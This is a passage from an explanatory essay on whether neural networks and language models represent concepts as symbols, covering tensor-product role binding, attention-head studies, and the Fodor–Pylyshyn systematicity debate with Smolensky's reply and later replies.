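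The copied value worked less often when the numbers were large or when the old and new values were far apart, so the count behaved less like a computer's variable in those cases. Grant and colleagues call such variables graded. Two-layer transformers instead recomputed the count from all the tokens at every step.

The results also depended on the matching method. In one version of the task, a flexible method matched the same recurrent networks to two different programs more than 95 percent of the time. One program kept a single count that went up and then down, and the other kept two counts and compared them. As with the equation for sentences, a successful match doesn't show exactly which scheme the network uses.

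### Attention heads that track a pattern

McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of a network's vectors but do not explain how the network computes that structure. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) traced the computation for a simpler kind of role in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B three-word groups, each using two unrelated words, that followed one of two rules. The third word repeats the first in ABA ("cat lamp cat") and the second in ABB ("cat lamp lamp"). Given two complete groups, the model finished a third correctly 95 percent of the time.

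The model relied mainly on three sets of attention heads. Heads in early layers compared the words in each group and marked the last one as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it matched. Heads in the middle layers used the completed groups to predict whether an A or a B should come next. Heads in later layers then found the word with that role in the unfinished group. For "fish door", the model would predict an A and retrieve "fish".

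To check this, Yang and colleagues compared "cat lamp cat" with "lamp cat cat". Both end in "cat", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the activations of the early or middle heads between such prompts shifted the answer towards the other rule. Switching off the most important heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them for a similar effect.

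The markers for A and B kept some information about the particular word, so they were not completely abstract. "Same as the first word" is also a much simpler role than "subject". Still, the heads show one way a transformer can assign a role to an arbitrary word and later look up the word with that role.

### The vector for "cats" inside the structure

The symbolic structure in these experiments is itself made of vectors. Before $W$ changes the coordinates, the similarity between two pairs is

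$$(f\otimes r)\cdot(f'\otimes r')=(f\cdot f')\,(r\cdot r')$$

If the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" have length one and a cosine of 0.8, then "cats as subject" and "dogs as subject" also have a cosine of 0.8. The vector for "cats" can be close to the one for "dogs" and far from the one for "lorries", while all three words can still be either subject or object. Combining category vectors with positions therefore doesn't require the vectors to have an arbitrary form.

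The equation doesn't require fillers to be discrete. It also works for a filler halfway between "cats" and "dogs" in the subject role. McCoy and colleagues used whole words, letters and numbers, so their results don't show how a network handles fillers in between. Evidence that language models can combine "cats" with different roles doesn't settle whether they represent "cats" as a point, a region or a direction. To test whether the form of fillers is arbitrary, someone could check whether the fitted vector for "poet" is closer to the vector for "writer" than to the one for "plumber".

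The results also don't carry over easily from the word "cat" to photographs of cats. A classifier that gives each photograph a single label doesn't need roles, and the networks that sorted letters alphabetically represented order only weakly. Roles would be more useful in a network that matches pictures with captions, since a cat chasing a dog and a dog chasing a cat need different captions. But Wattenberg and Viégas report that a search for this kind of binding in one such network, CLIP, got largely negative results.

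## Whether the two accounts are rivals

A language model could represent "cats" close to "dogs" in activation space and still use either word as a subject or an object, so one network could fit both accounts. In the 1980s, when neural networks were tiny, philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about whether this is possible. They wanted to know how the human mind works, but they meant their arguments to cover networks in general.

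### Why "John loves the girl" comes with its reverse

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple connected units. They accepted that such networks have states that represent things, and that a network of neurons could carry out any symbolic process. Unlike Harnad, they didn't require a symbolic mind to contain explicit rules. In what they called a Classical model, complex representations must have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole must depend on what the parts mean and how they fit together. The model's mental processes must also respond to this structure.

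They illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". Such a machine could, for example, infer "cats purr" from "cats purr and dogs bark". The Classical machine writes sentences on a tape, and when it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The network has one node for the long sentence and another for the short one, and activity in the first sets off the second. Both machines reach the right conclusion, but the long sentence on the tape contains the short one, while the node for the long sentence has no meaningful parts. Its label looks complex, but the network would run the same way with any other label. Replacing each node with a pattern over many neurons doesn't change this, because the individual neurons need not mean anything.

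Their best-known argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why these abilities go together.
3. The only available explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions.
4. A network has representations with such parts only if it merely implements a symbol system.

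A network therefore either can't explain this feature of thought, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity, or explains it without offering an alternative to symbols. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for connectionists.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without being able to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker can say one but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expected that an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger, though they acknowledged that this was a question for experiments.

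An older argument for symbols relied on the claim that people can, in principle, understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reply that real people have limited memories and get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this reply because it needs only two short sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a network with separate features for "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved". If these features are basic, they are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle", so a network could have one without the other. McCoy and colleagues tested this possibility by leaving pairs such as "C in third place" out of their fit, and most of the networks did not work this way.

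That result doesn't fully answer the argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the structure of the mind to guarantee systematicity. A network trained on both sentences can handle both, but someone could have trained it on only one. McCoy and colleagues explain how orderly representations can arise without that guarantee. In word2vec, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" sometimes gives roughly the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, its vector would have stayed arbitrary, even if the other words' vectors were orderly.

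The same explanation could cover the small networks that made errors with "hedgehog" as an object after training with it only as a subject. A current language model would rarely have this trouble with a new word in its prompt. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that a network's design allows for gaps, but they gave much less reason to think that a network trained on ordinary language would have many of them, or that learning contributes nothing to people's own systematicity.

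### Constituents without a tape

Smolensky denied the fourth premise. He agreed that mental representations need constituents, and he used tensor products to give a network's vectors constituents without a tape. He also denied that a network with constituents must be a mere implementation.

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes a network as satisfying many soft constraints, each of which favours some answers without requiring them. Suppose a network identifies who is chasing whom by adding up points for each noun. The noun before the verb gets 5 points, and the noun that more plausibly chases the other gets up to 6. In "dogs chase cats", "dogs" gets 5 points for position and 3 for plausibility, so it wins by 8 to 0. In "mice chase cats", "cats" gets the 3 points for plausibility, but "mice" still wins by 5 to 3. On sentences like these, the network behaves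 as if it applied the rule "the noun before the verb is the chaser". But in "cheese chases mice", plausibility is worth the full 6 points, so the network wrongly picks "mice" by 6 to 5.

The rule summarizes this network well, but the network never applies it. Smolensky holds that the numerical description is exact and the symbolic description approximates it, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. In an implementation, the higher-level description is also exact, as when a Python program specifies what the computer running it will calculate without mentioning voltages.

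*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) rejected Smolensky's solution. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin had already objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't actually present in it. A tape that contains "cats chase dogs" also contains "cats", but every number in the sentence's vector can mix contributions from all three words, just as 10 can be the sum of 6 and 4 without containing a 6. If the parts aren't present, they can't cause anything, so they can't explain why someone who can think "cats chase dogs" can also think "dogs chase cats".

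The edits that McCoy and colleagues made to GPT-OSS-20b are fairly strong evidence against this objection. Replacing one subject with another changed every number in the vector, and the model then usually answered as if the sentence had a different subject. No single number was reserved for the subject, but a part of the vector can have its own effect without having its own numbers. Similarly, the northward component of a ball's velocity isn't a separate piece of the ball, yet it determines when the ball reaches a wall to the north.

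A supporter of Fodor could reply that only the complete vector causes the model's answer, and that each edit replaces one complete vector with another. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the edits have predictable effects. The contribution of "cats as subject" comes from one equation fitted to many sentences, so it works alongside many different verbs and objects, which would be a coincidence if only complete vectors mattered.

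Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argued that structured representation couldn't be the main disagreement, because connectionists had already tried many times to build it into networks. The remaining question from the fourth premise is whether symbolic descriptions of these networks are exactly or only approximately true.

### Whether two networks can share the concept of a dog

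Fodor's systematicity objection concerns whole thoughts, but he also had an objection about single concepts. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed a theory called state-space semantics, in which a concept is a position in a space of activations. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore replied that a position is defined only relative to a set of axes. If one network has two neurons and another has three, no point in the first space is also a point in the second. Even if the networks have the same number of neurons, their axes may represent different things. Two people with different brains could then never share the concept of a dog, and if one called an animal a dog and the other denied it, it would be hard to say what they disagreed about.

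Artificial networks have this problem in an acute form, because two copies of the same design that start from different random weights end up with different axes. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the axes. It compares distances within one network to distances within another:

$$r=\mathrm{corr}\bigl(\|h^A_i-h^A_j\|,\ \|h^B_i-h^B_j\|\bigr)$$

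Here $h^A_i$ and $h^B_i$ are the activation vectors of networks A and B for input $i$. The researcher calculates the distance between every pair of inputs in A, does the same in B, and correlates the two lists of distances.

Suppose network A has two neurons and places a cat at (0, 0), a dog at (3, 0) and a lorry at (0, 4). Network B has three neurons and places them at (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (9, 1, 1). Network C has two neurons, like A, but places the cat at (3, 0), the dog at (0, 4) and the lorry at (0, 0).

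| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Cat and lorry | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Dog and lorry | 5 | 10 | 4 |

The correlation between A and B is 1, although they have different numbers of neurons and their coordinates for the three things aren't comparable. A and C have spaces with the same number of axes and use the same three points, but their correlation is −0.5.

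Laakso and Cottrell applied the measure to networks trained on the same categorisation task and found similar hidden-layer representations, even when the networks had different numbers of hidden neurons and received the inputs in different encodings. This contradicts the claim that networks with different axes have nothing in common. It also fits the later finding that separately trained networks preserve the angles between related items well enough for researchers to translate one network's vectors into another's.

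The measure gives a degree of similarity, though, and Fodor and Lepore required the concepts to be identical. A correlation of 0.9 doesn't show whether two networks share one concept of a dog or have two similar concepts. Defenders of state-space semantics can accept this, since people's ideas of a dog probably differ a little too. But they then have to say how similar two concepts must be for the people or networks that have them to be talking about the same thing, and the measure doesn't provide that threshold.

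Similar distances can also have different causes. If every cat in a set of photographs is on a sofa, every dog is in a park and every lorry is on a motorway, a network that recognises only the backgrounds could have the same distances as one that recognises the animals and vehicles. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher would need a photograph of, say, a cat in a park. Neuroscientists call this way of comparing distances representational similarity analysis, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how researchers can draw wrong conclusions about mechanism from it.

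Two networks could also agree and both be wrong about the world, so some philosophers compare a network with what it represents instead of with another network. On structural-resemblance accounts, the relations between representations should correspond to the relations between the things they represent. A network would then represent dogs partly because the distances between its representations reflect how dogs differ from cats and lorries. Townsend (2023) tested such accounts with an extended version of Laakso and Cottrell's method.

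Neural collapse is a problem for every version of this answer. In a fully collapsed layer, the class averages are all equally far apart, so swapping two of them would leave the distances unchanged, and the distances can't be used to tell which point stands for dogs. The dog point can be identified only through its connections to the rest of the system, because photographs of dogs lead to it and it leads to the label "dog". Comparing distances therefore works well for representations arranged by similarity, but not for those whose form is arbitrary.

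### Three views of what symbols are worth

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions on how symbolic theories relate to neural networks. *Eliminativism* holds that network explanations can replace symbolic ones, which are at best a rough summary. *Implementationalism* holds that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one internally. *Limitivism* holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice.

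| Position | Symbolic description of a network | Who has held it |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Sometimes useful, often misleading | David Rumelhart, James McClelland and other connectionists |
| Limitivism | Approximately true, and needed to explain what the network does | Smolensky; McCoy and colleagues |
| Implementationalism | Exactly true at its own level | Fodor and Pylyshyn; Gary Marcus |

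The word "eliminativism" can be confusing here because Fodor and Pylyshyn used it for the view that psychology can do without representations. The connectionists in the table want to eliminate symbols but keep representations.

McCoy and colleagues consider their results evidence for limitivism. Edits to GPT-OSS-20b based on symbolic structure had the predicted effect about 90 percent of the time. That is far too often for the structure to be irrelevant, but a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time. McCoy and colleagues give more weight to the decoder for full stops, which did better with the equation's idealised vectors (96 percent) than with the model's own (71 percent).

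The decoder had trained only on the model's own vectors, so it must have learned the structure from them. But those vectors had the structure only approximately, since idealised ones brought an improvement. Networks might come closer to symbol systems with more training, greater size, higher numerical precision or less noise, and McCoy and colleagues don't commit themselves to any one of these.

An implementationalist could accept all these numbers and attribute the gap of 25 percentage points to performance. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish what people know from what they can do with limited memory to explain why people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Similarly, GPT-OSS-20b might have a symbolic representation of a sentence that noise makes hard to read. A computer chip likewise implements logic, rather than only approximating it, even though its voltages are never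 exactly at their ideal values.

The comparison with a chip depends on error correction, however. A chip restores its voltages at every step, so small errors disappear before they can add up. Some language models may do something similar, since Janiak and colleagues found regions of activation space in which a change to a vector hardly affects the output. But nobody has shown that these regions correspond to words in grammatical roles. Without error correction, errors could add up over a long calculation and make the symbolic description fail.

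Eliminativists would interpret the gap differently. Some of the equation's advantage may come from information that the model had lost. A decoder that does better with a tidied-up input doesn't show that the model uses the tidy version. The edits are harder to dismiss because they changed the model's own answers. Still, an eliminativist can say that the real explanation would be found in the 10 percent of failures, and that the symbolic equation doesn't explain them.

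These readings differ over what the deviations are, and researchers could test this. For each sentence, they could subtract the equation's vector from the model's and add the remainder to the equation's vector for a different sentence. If the decoder's accuracy again fell to about 71 percent, the remainder would be acting like noise, as the implementationalist reading suggests. A clearly different accuracy would mean that the remainder depends on its own sentence, so the symbolic description leaves out something systematic. Researchers could also examine the decoder's mistakes. If it confused "poet" with "writer" more often than with "plumber", the deviations would reflect similarity in meaning.

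McCoy and colleagues think the deviations may be useful because they might let a network combine orderly structure with the fuzzy, statistical side of language, which symbolic theories handle badly. They also point out that even an exact implementation, unlike an ordinary symbolic program, might lose accuracy gradually when damaged instead of failing completely, and could learn by small adjustments to its weights.

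### Concepts as vectors and thoughts as sentences

The same disagreement continues in research on human concepts. In 2024, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues argued that concepts are probably vectors. In 2023, Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the language of thought, the hypothesis that people think in an internal medium structured like sentences. The two conclusions are less opposed than they sound, because Piantadosi and colleagues mainly address what a concept consists of, while Quilty-Dunn and colleagues mainly address how concepts combine.

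The two accounts can be compatible, since tensor products assign vectors to roles in a structure. Researchers have designed several other ways to store structures in vectors, and McCoy and colleagues report that all the major ones are special cases of their equation. So finding that human concepts are vectors wouldn't by itself refute the language of thought, and evidence that thoughts have constituents wouldn't show that concepts aren't vectors.

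The two accounts do conflict over whether a concept stays the same when it combines with others. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a word has to make roughly the same contribution to every expression that contains it. That is why we can infer that a brown cow is brown and is a cow. If "brown" meant "dead" whenever it came before a noun, the inference would fail. Idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are exceptions, since knowing what the individual words mean is little help in understanding the phrase.

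Smolensky argued that how a concept is represented depends heavily on context. He imagined finding the representation of coffee by subtracting "can without coffee" from "can with coffee", then doing the same with a tree or a man instead of a can. He expected the three results to differ, since coffee in a can is ground powder and coffee on a tree is a berry. Vectors could represent these as three nearby points. A strict language of thought would need either one symbol that ignores the differences or three symbols with no built-in resemblance.

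Researchers can test this in a language model by repeating the subtraction for many contexts. If the results were almost identical, the model would have one representation of "coffee" that it reuses everywhere. If they varied with the context, "coffee" would be a region, and the symbolic description would be a good approximation only for contexts that lie close together.

People's ability to combine ideas and learn quickly was once among the best evidence that human minds are symbolic. Griffiths and colleagues (2025) argue that such behaviour no longer shows that a mind uses symbols internally, because current neural networks have similar abilities. They still consider symbols important, because networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as written language and computer code. Symbols may therefore describe the problem a network has to solve better than they describe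 how it solves it.

McCoy and colleagues agree that symbolic structure might emerge in networks only because their training data already has it. They also note that language models are trained on far more language than any child hears, so a learner with a child's experience might still need a built-in tendency towards symbols. Both possibilities would limit how much the results from GPT-OSS-20b can show about minds in general. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has much less exposure to symbols, because only its labels are symbolic.

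### When two descriptions of a network conflict

Perhaps two descriptions of a network conflict only if they predict different behaviour. This seems right in the simplest cases. Choosing the category with the nearest average and checking which side of a line an animal falls on give the same answer for every animal, so nobody has to decide which is true. A small classifier and its equivalent decision tree don't conflict either.

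The principle fails if "behaviour" means only the answers a network gives to ordinary inputs. Yudkowsky's two diagrams can match on all of these answers, yet at most one can correctly describe a given network. We can repair the principle by counting the results of interventions as behaviour, even interventions that never happen in normal use.

Some disputes about symbols pass this broader test. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that a symbol's structure must help cause what a system does, so their theory makes predictions about what happens when someone changes that structure. Similarly, if a network stored explicit rules, changing its rule about mammals should also change its answers about dogs.

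Other apparent conflicts arise because the two accounts describe different relations. Otsuka represents the classical view of concepts by a lattice, which is a hierarchy in which any two concepts have a more general concept above them both and a more specific one below them both. The relation "is a kind of" runs in one direction and carries through a chain, so if dogs are canines and canines are mammals, dogs are mammals. Similarity runs in both directions, but a chain of small resemblances can connect two things that are nothing alike. A network could represent both relations, and a description of one wouldn't contradict a description of the other.

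Implementationalism is harder to fit into the principle because it is a claim about every network that behaves systematically. An implementationalist and an eliminativist might agree about every possible intervention on GPT-OSS-20b and still disagree about a network that nobody has built yet. The implementationalist predicts that any network with the same abilities will have constituents. Their theories can therefore conflict even when their descriptions of one network are compatible. A single network that was just as systematic but had no constituents would refute the prediction, but finding many networks with constituents would not prove it, since similar training data could explain why they all have them.

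The two accounts make different predictions about what happens halfway between cats and dogs, and about whether teaching a model something about one animal affects its answers about the other. Suppose researchers trained a language model to answer "blue" when asked for the secret colour of cats, then asked it for the secret colours of dogs and lorries. If the model represented each category by an arbitrary symbol and stored the new fact under "cat", it should be no more likely to answer "blue" for dogs than for lorries. If it represented categories by position, some of the change should carry over to dogs because their vectors are close to those of cats. The researchers would need to use an arbitrary fact like this one, because a symbolic system could also transfer a sensible fact from cats to dogs by using a rule about pets.
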